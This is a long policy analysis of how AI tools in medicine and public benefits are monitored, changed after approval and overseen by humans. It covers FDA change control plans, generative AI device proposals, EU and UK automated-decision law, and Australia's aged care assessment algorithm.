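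ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor AI devices in real use. According to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026), ECRI will recruit American hospitals until March 2027, analyse more than 12 months of their data, and publish interactive dashboards and evaluation reports. The plan also includes laboratory tests, which can show whether an update has changed a product's answers to the same cases. The hospital data can show whether patients or working practices have changed.

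If data collection starts when recruitment ends, the first full year of results will arrive in spring 2028. The hospitals that volunteer will probably be the ones that already monitor their tools, so the dashboards could overstate how well the tools perform in small rural hospitals. ECRI should deliberately recruit some small rural hospitals and pay for their staff time.

ECRI has already opened its problem-reporting network to AI errors. In its survey of 124 people, most of them responsible for safety or quality, 31% said they had seen an AI output they thought was wrong in the past year, and 9% said an error had reached a patient or affected a decision. The sample is too small and selective to estimate a national rate. But 35% were unsure whether they had seen an error, which is a problem for a system that depends on people to report them.

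### Who pays and who is liable

The FDA received more than 100 comments when it asked how to monitor AI devices. Developers and hospitals each argued against bearing the main burden of monitoring. MedTech Dive reports that AdvaMed, a developers' association, opposed "duplicative or prescriptive" requirements and wanted the FDA to use its existing quality rules. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association said that locked models, which don't change on their own, may not need monitoring after sale.

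That argument is wrong about what causes drift. A locked model cannot adapt when patients change, and the first Epic sepsis model had fixed weights. In *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a paper for the think tank Paragon Health Institute, Coleman (2025) rightly says that testing before sale isn't enough where unpredictable behaviour may emerge only gradually as the data changes. Developers have a stronger argument about cost, because high fixed costs would favour the largest suppliers.

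The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) argues that suppliers must be accountable for the AI tools they sell, because hospitals can't see how the tools work and many rural hospitals lack the staff to monitor them. It asks for standards that would require suppliers to measure performance, investigate when it crosses a set limit, and tell users. It also asks the FDA to exempt decision-support software that falls outside the device rules, although a hospital may rely on such software every day.

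The developer and the hospital need to monitor performance together, because the developer can compare many hospitals and explain changes in the software, while the hospital has the patients' outcomes and controls what happens on the ward. The fairest division of the work is for the developer to pay for the analysis, as part of the software's price, and for the hospital to supply outcomes and act on alarms. Public money should cover small hospitals' costs, since everyone else benefits from their data. Developers shouldn't be the only ones to see the results, because they lose sales when the results are bad.

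Liability is less settled. In the United States, an injured patient can generally sue a hospital or doctor for careless treatment and a developer for a defective product, but courts have decided few cases about medical AI. If a model had drifted, the hospital could blame the developer for selling a model whose performance declined, and the developer could blame the hospital for not noticing. Monitoring also creates evidence that a hospital knew about a problem, so its lawyers may prefer not to monitor. Courts could remove that incentive by treating a failure to monitor as carelessness in itself.

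The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products sold after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A developer can be liable for failing to supply an update needed to keep the software safe, as long as updates are within its control. The directive covers injury and damage to property but not purely financial loss, so a claimant who loses a benefit because a model has drifted will have to rely on other law.

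## Changing a system after approval

Drift changes how well a system performs while its software stays the same, but developers also change the software to correct faults, retrain models on newer cases and support new equipment. Each change makes the study that justified the product weaker evidence for the version in use. Without any review of changes, developers could replace an approved product with an untested one, but if regulators fully reviewed every change, known faults would stay in use for months.

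### Locked and adaptive systems

A locked system keeps the same model until someone installs a new version. An adaptive system changes its own model as new data arrives, without a person approving each change. The FDA calls this continuous learning. Norway's health directorate, Helsedirektoratet, noted that the FDA had authorised no device of this kind as of November 2024. Adaptive systems are harder to regulate because the model may have changed by the time its test results arrive.

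Regulators need a rule for deciding which changes require a new review. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a cleared device needs a new submission if a change could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, or if there is a major change in its intended use. Developers record smaller changes in their own files.

Under the EU's AI Act, a "substantial modification" is a change that the developer did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Once the postponed rules apply, such a change will require a new assessment. A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system will take on the developer's legal duties, so it should get legal advice before retraining a model it has bought.

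### Approving changes in advance

A predetermined change control plan lists future changes to a system and their tests for a regulator to approve in advance. The developer submits the plan with its application, and the FDA reviews them together. Plans appeared as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and Congress wrote them into law in 2022. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a reissue of the 2024 document.

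A plan has three parts. The table uses the invented example of software that flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and is cleared for two makes of scanner.

| Part of the plan | What it contains | Example: adding a third make of scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Specific, limited changes that the developer can verify | Retrain the model to read images from the new scanner |
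| Modification protocol | Data, retraining methods, tests with pass marks, and steps for release and rollback | Test at three hospitals that supplied no training data, with 300 affected patients on the new scanner and 300 on the old ones |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined, including bias | Retraining could make the software worse on the old scanners |

Suppose the protocol sets two requirements. On the new scanner, the whole 95% confidence interval for sensitivity must lie above 80%. On the old scanners, measured sensitivity must not fall by more than 2 percentage points. The retrained model finds 255 of the 300 affected patients on the new scanner, or 85%, with an interval from 81% to 89%, so it meets the first requirement. On the old scanners, the original model found 264 of 300 (88%) and the retrained model finds 252 (84%), a fall of 4 points,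 so it fails the second. The developer can't release this version under the plan, but can retrain the model again within the protocol or apply to the FDA in the ordinary way.

If the update had passed both tests, the developer could have released it without another submission. Adding CT scans would still need one because the plan doesn't mention them, and so would offering the software directly to patients. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) gives similar examples from the guidance. Under an approved plan, a developer may retrain a patient monitor to reduce false alarms, but not add a new prediction. It may extend a skin-lesion tool to more smartphones that meet a minimum camera standard, but not add heat imaging. Most changes to the plan also need a new submission, and a developer that departs from an approved plan may be selling the device illegally.

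Plans can still let quality slip over successive updates. If each update may be 2 percentage points worse than the one before, five updates could take sensitivity from 88% to 78% without breaking the rule, so the protocol should compare each version with the one the FDA originally reviewed. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that an inadequate model will pass. If each such model has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a developer that tries ten of them on fresh data has about a 40% chance that at least one will pass. The protocol should limit the number of attempts or require the developer to report them all.

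A hospital also can't tell from the approval of a plan whether its own threshold still suits the new version. Brown and Szewczyk report that the FDA wants developers to explain in the labelling what changed and what evidence supports the change. A hospital can also run both versions on the same 1,000 patients in shadow deployment. If the versions disagree about 40 patients, a clinician needs to read only those 40 records to see which version found more true cases. This takes far less work than a new validation study and should be routine.

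### When another company changes the model

Change control plans are designed for products that change only when the developer decides to change them. Developers of generative AI products often lack that control because many of these products are built around a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company trained. If that company updates the model, the medical product changes too. Generative AI may also give different answers to the same question.

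Few such products have reached the FDA. Mesko found none on the agency's list in September 2026, but Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) cites UpDoc, which was cleared in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model for conversation but follows a fixed underlying protocol. The two accounts may differ only in how they define "generative".

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions about how to regulate these devices. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. It states that the FDA is not proposing any policy change and has not addressed whether current law would allow the approaches described.

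The FDA would assess risk on two scales. The first is how independently the software acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four levels: information that doesn't direct the user, such as a heart-risk score; information that does, such as strong advice to go to an emergency department; action under a clinician's supervision; and fully autonomous action. The second scale is the harm a wrong output could cause. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat would rank below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even if both were similarly supervised.

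Advice on adjusting insulin can rank high on the FDA's scales even though the software only provides information, and adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower its rank. The FDA would also look at whole conversations, because a chat that begins with general information can end with instructions to the patient. Sending everyone to hospital would count as an error, and so would failing to send someone who needed to go. Covington points out that the FDA has not explained how much evidence each position on the scales would require, or how the scales relate to the existing risk classes.

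### Examining software like a doctor

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" assessment modelled on how doctors qualify. The developer would first run benchmarks, which are reusable tests similar to written exams. Innolitics lists ten elements, including recognising emergencies, staying within the intended use when a user tries to trick the software, adjusting doses for weight and kidney function, and answering reworded questions consistently.

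Clinical confirmation would come next, just as doctors practise under supervision after passing their exams. The options would range from a retrospective test to a prospective study, with shadow deployment, tests with trained actors and clinicians' review of real cases in between. The FDA would not always require a prospective study. The developer would test the finished product rather than the foundation model alone, because instructions, data sources and safeguards all affect what the user sees.

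This is a sensible way to test software that accepts any question, but the comparison with doctors is limited. A foundation model's training data may have included the public benchmark used to test it, whereas a doctor has normally not seen the exam answers in advance. An update can also change the model overnight, much faster than a doctor's abilities normally change. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) adds that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names. It argues that the FDA should first explain how developers are to specify what a product with varied outputs must do, because the pass marks depend on that specification.

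The FDA also suggests a voluntary "master file" for foundation models. The model's developer would confidentially give the agency details such as its architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures in healthcare and any commitment to announce updates. Companies building devices could refer to the file without seeing its contents. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that a file would not authorise the model for any use, and that these companies would still have to show that their products were safe and effective. The file would help reviewers, but a device company needs advance notice of updates, which only a binding contract can guarantee.

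Small errors matter more in agentic systems because these systems plan and carry out tasks in several steps, and the errors accumulate. If each of ten steps is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole task is right only about 90% of the time. The benchmarks for these systems would test whether they detect tool failures and stop for human approval before doing anything irreversible.

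### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring afterwards

The most important question in the paper is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a generative device goes on sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, argues that it should. It says a study before sale tests one version on one group of patients and can bankrupt a small company, whereas monitoring covers later versions and catches failures nobody predicted. The firm would profit from the change, but its description of both methods is fair. Whether patients would gain depends on how quickly monitoring detects harm, whether anyone acts on it, and whether hospitals can stop using the product.

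According to the law firm WSGR, the FDA describes three kinds of monitoring: repeating the benchmarks, having independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watching for drift. Repeating the benchmarks every night could reveal a change in the foundation model within a day, but it wouldn't reveal that patients had started asking different questions.

Reviewing samples is a slow way to find dangerous errors when they are rare. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is dangerous and the product gives 100,000 answers a month. Clinicians would have to review about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer. At 300 reviews a month, that takes ten months, during which the product gives about 1,000 dangerous answers. The FDA asks whether other AI systems could do some of this monitoring. They could read every answer, but a system built on the same foundation model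 as the product may miss the same errors.

Weak evidence before sale also makes it harder for later monitoring to detect a decline, because that requires a reliable starting figure. A hospital that doesn't know whether a system's sensitivity began at 70% or 85% can't tell whether 75% is a decline. Monitoring therefore can't fully replace the original study.

Finding a problem helps only if someone is required to respond. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA has asked how to divide responsibility for monitoring among developers, clinicians, hospitals and others. Lee and colleagues found that some recalls of AI devices had stayed unresolved for years. An authorisation that expired unless the developer delivered adequate data would make the developer bear the consequences of delay. NICE's two-year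 recommendations for prostate software work somewhat like this.

Withdrawing a change can be technically impossible as well as unpopular. A developer can return to an earlier version of its product only if it still has access to the foundation model that version used, which the supplier may have retired. Innolitics advises developers to negotiate advance notice of changes and "version pinning", which keeps a product on one fixed version of the model. The FDA should require such terms before it accepts less evidence.

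Even quick withdrawal doesn't help a patient who has already bled after an unnecessary clot-dissolving drug. Accepting weaker evidence at approval because software can be withdrawn later is reasonable if its errors are minor and reversible, provided the initial evidence is good enough for a later decline in performance to be detected. For autonomous treatment decisions with severe consequences, the FDA should keep requiring strong evidence before approval.

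### Responses and legal authority

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Groups representing hospitals and doctors argue that developers should be responsible for their tools' safety and performance because developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

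Business groups are more worried about new barriers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales as a guide to evidence but not as a new classification system. The Chamber warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design products around the categories instead of the risks. It prefers tests of specific tasks to claims of general "competency", and objects to treating software for patients as riskier by default. The Chamber is right that preparing questions for a doctor's visit is much safer than recommending an immediate change of medication. But patients are less able than doctors to spot a wrong answer, so the FDA has good reason to consider who the user is.

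The legal doubts may matter more than the policy disagreements. Lenz thinks the proposals for evidence before sale fit existing processes, but those for monitoring may need new powers. She observes that the FDA's device centre has long said that later data can fill gaps in early evidence but has been reluctant to accept this in practice. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the agency's authority over devices able to do a doctor's work. American states license doctors, so neither the states nor the FDA might have clear authority over software that diagnoses and prescribes by itself. Covington thinks formal policy could take years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on changing AI devices in 2019 and its final guidance on change control plans in 2024.

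In 2023 Britain's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), agreed principles for change control plans with the FDA and Health Canada, including that plans should be narrow and based on evidence. It later started AI Airlock, a programme that uses real products to work through regulatory problems, and set up a national commission to advise on rules for AI in healthcare. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* describes a discussion in October 2026 between American and British regulators about rules better suited to generative products.

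### Changes to benefits systems

Benefits agencies face far less scrutiny than medical device developers when they change a system. Lowering a threshold, for example, can more than double the number of false alarms without any change to the code. A device developer would have to assess whether such a change needed FDA review, while a benefits agency can usually make it in an afternoon without consulting anyone outside the organisation.

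Arkansas had to give public notice before introducing its care algorithm, but a later correction to the code may not count as a new rule that requires notice. Canada's federal departments must update their published questionnaire when a system's function or scope changes. In the EU, a substantial modification will require a new assessment, but the developers of benefits systems will carry it out themselves, so an agency that builds its own model will approve its own changes.

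An agency could adopt a change control plan voluntarily, and testing would often be easier than in medicine because the agency already holds the claims. Before changing a care formula, for example, it could run the new version in shadow deployment and have people from outside the project review the largest proposed cuts. The agency should also record which version it used to decide each case. If it later finds a fault, it can identify everyone affected and repay them without waiting for complaints.

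## What makes a decision a human one in law

An agency that approves its own software changes can still tell the public that a person decides every case, and hospitals and insurers often say the same. Whether this is true matters legally because several laws give people extra rights, or forbid the decision, when no person took a real part in it.

A decision is solely automated if it takes effect without meaningful human involvement, meaning review by a person with the authority, information and time to reach a different decision. The DWP makes such decisions when it automatically approves low-risk advances. A court may also treat a decision as automated if a person signs it but has no practical way to change the software's result.

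A reviewer can have the authority to change a decision but not the time to examine it, or the reverse. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Those doctors had the authority to approve a claim, but nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds. Australia's aged care assessors may spend three hours on one older person but have no power to change the result.

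### The legal tests

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises with safeguards, or that the person has explicitly accepted. Guidance from European data protection regulators says that human review must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this to Uber, which said that staff had reviewed its software's fraud findings before blocking drivers' accounts. The court held that Uber had not shown that the staff's role was much more than symbolic.

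In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the organisation receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the bank had made the decision. If the court had agreed, organisations could have avoided Article 22 by having one produce the score and another make the decision. The woman would have had no remedy, because the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA would have owed her no explanation.

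The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. This evidence is useful but ambiguous, since staff may follow a score because it is usually right. An agency could show that its staff really decide by recording what they do when the file contradicts the score.

Once the EU AI Act's postponed rules apply, Article 14 will require developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, watch for automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse an output. Article 26(2) will require deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires a person to decide each case, so a benefits system could satisfy both and still make decisions that are solely automated under the GDPR.

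The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law. It defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. The Act is more permissive than the old rule, generally allowing significant automated decisions if the organisation tells the person affected and lets them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on health, ethnicity and other sensitive data, so a model for disability benefits that uses health data would face a stricter test than one that uses only income. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, so the definition could change.

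American health insurance rules protect people only against refusals. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, insurers may use AI to assess whether treatment is medically necessary, and the software may approve treatment by itself, but only a doctor or another qualified professional may refuse, delay or reduce care on that ground. The AI must also use the patient's own history and circumstances, and may not rely solely on group data.

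Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for older people, set a similar condition in WISeR, a pilot that began in six states in January 2026. Private companies use AI to check whether certain procedures, such as knee arthroscopy for arthritis, are justified before Medicare pays for them. A licensed clinician must make any decision not to pay. But the companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, so the clinician works for a business that gains from refusals. Even a clinician with enough authority, information and time would face that pressure. Medicare would do better to pay a fixed fee per case and have outside clinicians re-examine a random sample of refusals.

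Australia has no general equivalent of Article 22. In *Pintarich* (2018), its Federal Court considered whether a computer-generated letter from the tax office, which appeared to waive interest on a man's debt, was a decision. Two of the three judges held that it was not, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. On that reasoning, an official who approves an automated result must go through some mental process, but may not have to consider the result itself.

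### How Australian assessors lost the override

The Integrated Assessment Tool gained most of its power on 1 November 2025, when Australia introduced a new Aged Care Act and a home care programme called Support at Home. The programme's eight funding levels range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. An error of one level changes a person's funding by between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, according to Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire*.

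An assessor enters the answers, the algorithm calculates a level, and a second person, the assessment delegate, formally makes the decision. Until November, staff could override the result. According to internal documents from October 2025, which the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law, assessors must now accept the result whenever they recommend continuing home support. They may depart from it only to recommend residential care or certain short-term services. The override button stayed on the screen, but the department planned to monitor its use and raise any misuse with the assessors' employers.

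The department argued that the Act requires delegates to follow the criteria in rule 81-10, which leave no room for another level. Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*, objected that the rule does not mention overrides. The department's argument is stronger, because a delegate has only the powers the law gives, and the rule's silence on overrides does not create a power to depart from fixed criteria. But the senator also said that nobody had told the parliamentary committee scrutinising the rules that guidance would ban overrides. Parliament therefore had little chance to debate the rule's most important effect.

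Officials defended the change at a Senate hearing in early 2026, reported in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for if an algorithm makes Support at*. They said that under the old system, people with similar needs received very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Nationally, between 20% and 25% of care packages were at the highest level, but the share reached 60% in some places. Clients had also accumulated A$4 billion in unspent funding.

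These figures are evidence of a real problem, but they don't measure its size. A district with many frail people should have more high-level packages, and money can go unspent because no care worker is available. Paired assessments of the same people would have shown how inconsistent the old system was.

At the hearing, the independent senator David Pocock asked what a delegate was for if the delegate could not change the outcome. An official, Julia Atkinson, replied that the delegate checks that the answers accurately represent the person. She described the assessor's decision as the decision "to run the algorithm". Under the reasoning in *Pintarich*, deciding to run the algorithm may take enough mental effort to make a valid decision, but it is not meaningful human involvement in setting the level of care. Assessors can also write free-text notes, which help them draw up a support plan,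 but the algorithm does not use the notes.

### What the trials had tested

When staff asked how anyone could know the algorithm was right, the department's prepared answer was that it was built on over 22,000 assessments. The assessments came from a 2023 trial. Taylor Fry, a consultancy, reviewed the trial data for the department and judged whether it was good enough to build a classification that would work alongside funding assessments. It considered the possibility that a person would still make the final funding decision important to its opinion. Its remit did not cover whether the system could replace that person. Taylor Fry also found that assessors had used some questionnaires, including those for depression and incontinence, in fewer than 3% of cases, probably because few people met the criteria for them.

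After the trial, the department had assessors use the tool from July 2024 before moving to full automation. Over 200,000 assessments in the following year informed changes to the algorithm. Staff could still override results in that period, so a record of how often they did so, and why, would have been the best available evidence on whether the override was needed. But officials could not tell the hearing how many times delegates had challenged the algorithm.

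In one email in the papers, an official explained that the published rules contain the first two layers of the calculation, but not the regression equations in the third, which adjust for "compounding factors". Regression equations are statistical formulas, normally fitted to data, so the tool is partly a written rule and partly something closer to a learned model. This weakens the department's claim that it only applies the law. The official added that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model".

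### Complaints and the Ombudsman's findings

Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports 989 requests for review between November 2025 and early June 2026, compared with 170 in the whole previous financial year. That is about ten times the earlier monthly rate. The department had finished 606 of the reviews. It upheld 92 decisions and changed or cancelled 132, while applicants withdrew 215 requests and 102 had no legal standing. Liao's figures do not account for the other 65.

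The department changed its decision in 22% of the cases it closed, but in 59% of those where it either upheld or changed the decision. The second figure is more informative about disputed results, because a withdrawn request doesn't show whether the level was right. Neither figure is the error rate for everyone, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have been given too little.

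The aged care minister, Sam Rae, said in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026) that only half a percent of 260,000 assessments had led to a review request. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because a frail person who doesn't know how the algorithm reached its result has little basis for challenging it, and a review can take 90 days. Rae also accepted that the ordinary review suits mistakes in the clinical assessment, and that a different route is needed when the answers are right but the tool doesn't capture the person's needs.

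Other evidence comes from providers, who have a financial interest in higher funding. Ageing Australia, which represents them, has over 150 examples of incorrect results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Egan (2026), in *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*, reports a claim by the manager of one Queensland provider that the new system rejected 37% of the provider's requests for more care, whereas virtually none had failed before. The change might equally suggest that the old system was too generous.

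Before the override ended, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, had warned of this type of problem in *What if the computer is wrong* (2025). The Ombudsman opened an investigation into the aged care tool in April 2026 and published the findings on 26 October.

The Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Assessors had no legal authority to replace a result, even one they judged clinically inappropriate. The department had also failed to comply with two recommendations of the Robodebt inquiry, on explaining automated decisions and on having a body to audit them. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman could not yet tell whether outside experts could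 use it to reproduce results. Both the tool and the law had changed since the trials the department cited.

The Ombudsman did not examine whether the algorithm's results were clinically right. The findings therefore support the criticism that nobody can correct an error, but do not show how many errors there are. A clinician could estimate that number within months by reassessing a random sample of a few hundred people without seeing the algorithm's results.

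### The bill and the government's alternative

Opposition senator Anne Ruston introduced a bill that would let qualified assessors use their clinical judgement to change a result, require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and give people assessed since November 2025 a right to reassessment. The Senate passed it on 2 July 2026 with the support of the Coalition, the Greens and Pocock (The Greens, *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate*, 2026). The governing Labor party voted against it and has a majority in the House of Representatives, so the bill has not become law.

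Rae promised his own mechanism the same day (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). An assessment organisation that thinks the tool has failed someone will be able to refer the case to the head of the department, who can use discretion. The government expects this route to open in January 2027, for exceptional circumstances only. It has also commissioned an independent review of how the tool sets funding and priority, due in the first half of 2027.

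The Ombudsman recommended a broader law that would allow delegates themselves to replace a decision that is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation. Yesil (2026) reports in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* that a Senate committee also called for an override in an interim report, and adds that an override would not fix the scoring itself.

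Under the government's route, the head of the department can decide but will normally have only the file, and the assessor who has met the person cannot decide. In August a journalist asked whether a bureaucrat or a clinician would make these decisions. Rae promised clinical input but had not settled the details (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Minister Butler, doorstop* (2026)).

The route also depends on referrals staying rare. Rae expects this partly because of the number of review requests, but assessors who see every result may object more often than claimants do. If they disagreed with 2% of 260,000 results, the head of the department would receive 5,200 cases in about six months. The department would then have to delegate the decisions or discourage referrals. Giving the power to senior assessors in each region would be quicker and keep the decision closer to the person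 who did the interview.

### British caseworkers who never see the score

The DWP's model for benefit advances is nearly the reverse of the Australian arrangement. DWP caseworkers can approve or refuse a request that the model has flagged, and they don't see the score. *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, by the legal campaign group Foxglove, describes a three-year investigation by Foxglove and the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People into a DWP fraud model, presumably this one. Foxglove learned that staff receive a random mix of high-scoring and low-scoring cases. It could not prove that the algorithm made any decision about a claim, and the legal challenge ended.

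Hiding the score is a good safeguard, because a caseworker who doesn't know a request's score cannot be swayed by it. It also makes a challenge under the SCHUFA ruling difficult, since staff can hardly draw strongly on a score they have never seen. British courts need not follow that ruling, because it came after Britain left the EU.

Foxglove's conclusion that the algorithm doesn't lead to unfair targeting goes beyond this evidence, because the model still influences whose requests staff examine. The DWP's internal fairness analysis of February 2024, which The Guardian reported that December, found statistically significant differences in selection by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department answered that a person always makes the final decision.

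That answer doesn't deal with unequal selection, even if every caseworker is impartial. Suppose two groups each contain 10,000 honest applicants, and the model selects 20% of the first group and 10% of the second for review. The rest are approved automatically, with no check and no risk of wrongful refusal. If caseworkers wrongly refuse 5% of the applicants they review in both groups, they will refuse 100 people in the first group and 50 in the second. Another 1,900 people in the first group and 950 in the second will face a check before receiving their money.

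In *Bridges* in 2020, the Court of Appeal rejected a similar defence from South Wales Police, which argued that officers checked every match made by its facial recognition software before acting on it. The court held that this check did not by itself fulfil the force's equality duty to find out whether the software was biased. The DWP has the same duty, so it has to examine selection for bias separately from the decisions that follow.

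Only the automatic approvals are solely automated. They are probably lawful, because the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make benefit decisions if an official is responsible for its operation. They also give applicants what they asked for. The extra day's wait for people the model selects may be a "significant" effect, depending on the person's circumstances.

A caseworker who doesn't know about the score also can't explain why the model flagged a request, or notice that it keeps selecting people with a particular disability. Someone else at the DWP should therefore see the scores, the caseworkers' decisions and the group data together. That person should have the power to stop the model but would not decide individual claims.

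### The case for reserving decisions to people

One argument is that somebody must be answerable for a decision. Davy argues that automation spreads responsibility among so many people that it is hard to say who decided that an older person should get less support. In the Australian system, ministers chose the policy, experts scored the needs, statisticians fitted equations and an assessor pressed the button.

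The best reply is that a human signature can make this worse, by attaching a junior employee's name to a result they could not change. Institutions can also be responsible without a person deciding each case. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) holds that public bodies keep their obligations when they introduce technology. This reply is convincing. Responsibility is a reason to name a senior official who answers for the formula, but it doesn't show that a caseworker must decide every claim.

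The argument from individual circumstances is stronger. Any questionnaire leaves something out, and the Australian algorithm does not use the assessor's notes. It repeatedly underrated the urgency of motor neurone disease, which can disable a person within months. Defenders of the algorithm can reply that correcting the rule for everyone is fairer than relying on a sympathetic assessor. The government made such a correction in June 2026 by creating a priority route for people with the disease.

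But officials improve a rule only after enough people have suffered from the same omission for them to notice. Motor neurone disease has a name and campaigners, unlike an unusual combination of arthritis, poor sight and a husband with dementia. That combination may never occur often enough to justify a new rule, but an assessor can respond to it on the first visit.

The argument from dignity is that people should be able to put their case to someone who can understand it and respond. Hearing a sympathetic professional say that she agrees with you but can't help is arguably more humiliating than getting a refusal by letter. The reply is that human discretion can be degrading too, and claimants may prefer a quick form to an investigator who searches their home or comments on their appearance. Dignity therefore gives people good reason to want a hearing before they lose something, but little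 reason to insist on one before they are paid.

### Inconsistency, delay and cost

The main argument against human decisions is that people treat similar cases differently. Rae said of the rules, "They have to be the same for everyone." Consistency is a benefit, but a consistent system can still give too little care to everyone with the same unusual condition.

Whether an override improves accuracy depends on how well people use it. Suppose a tool gives the wrong level to 100 of 1,000 people.

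| | No override | Careful assessors | Careless assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong results that assessors correct | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Right results that assessors spoil | 0 | 45 (5% of 900) | 90 (10% of 900) |
| Wrong results at the end | 100 | 85 | 130 |

Most results start out right, so assessors who wrongly change even a small share of them can cancel the benefit of correcting the others. In this example, overrides stop helping once assessors wrongly change more than about 7% of correct results. Experiments can show how well reviewers use overrides in practice, but the department could also have studied its own assessors. It could require a written reason for every override, have a second clinician check a random sample, and retrain or restrict assessors who use the power badly. These steps would address inconsistency better than banning overrides, and the department would also learn where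 its algorithm fails.

Delay is a weaker objection in this case. Rae credits the new system with cutting the median wait for an assessment from as much as ten months to under a month. But an assessor who has already interviewed the person needs only a few more minutes to record a disagreement. If assessors overrode 5% of the 260,000 results and spent 20 minutes on each, the extra work would be about 4,300 hours, or under 1% of total assessment time if an average assessment takes two hours.

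In a system like the DWP's, where most requests never reach a person, human review would cost much more. Spending ten minutes on each of a million advance requests a year would take about 167,000 hours, or roughly 100 full-time staff. At £40,000 each, they would cost £4 million a year, while the model directly saved under £5 million over three years. Reviewing every approval would be a poor use of that money, because those applicants got what they wanted and random checks can estimate how much fraud gets through. California's rule avoids this expense by requiring a professional only when the insurer refuses, delays or reduces care.

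An override can also increase what the government spends on care. Moving 10,000 older Australians up by one funding level would cost between A$53 million and A$200 million a year. If a government decides it can't afford this, it should lower the published amounts or narrow the eligibility rules, because Parliament and voters can see those changes. Stopping assessors from correcting low results saves the same money by underfunding whoever the formula misjudges.

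## Whether human reviewers catch a system's errors

Giving a reviewer the power to override a system protects people only if the reviewer uses it well. Rules that require human oversight assume that:

1. Reviewers notice when an output is wrong.
2. They act on what they notice.
3. They seldom overturn outputs that were right.

### When review reduces errors

Review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce:

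error rate × share of errors caught > (1 − error rate) × share of correct outputs overturned

Suppose a system is wrong in 5% of cases, and reviewers catch 40% of its errors but also overturn 2% of its correct outputs. In 1,000 cases, they correct 20 of the 50 errors but introduce 19 among the 950 correct outputs, so the total falls only from 50 to 49.

Upgrading a system can turn a useful review into a harmful one, even if the reviewers work exactly as before. If the better system is wrong in only 2% of cases, the same reviewers correct 8 errors but change about 20 correct outputs to wrong ones, so the decisions would be more accurate without them.

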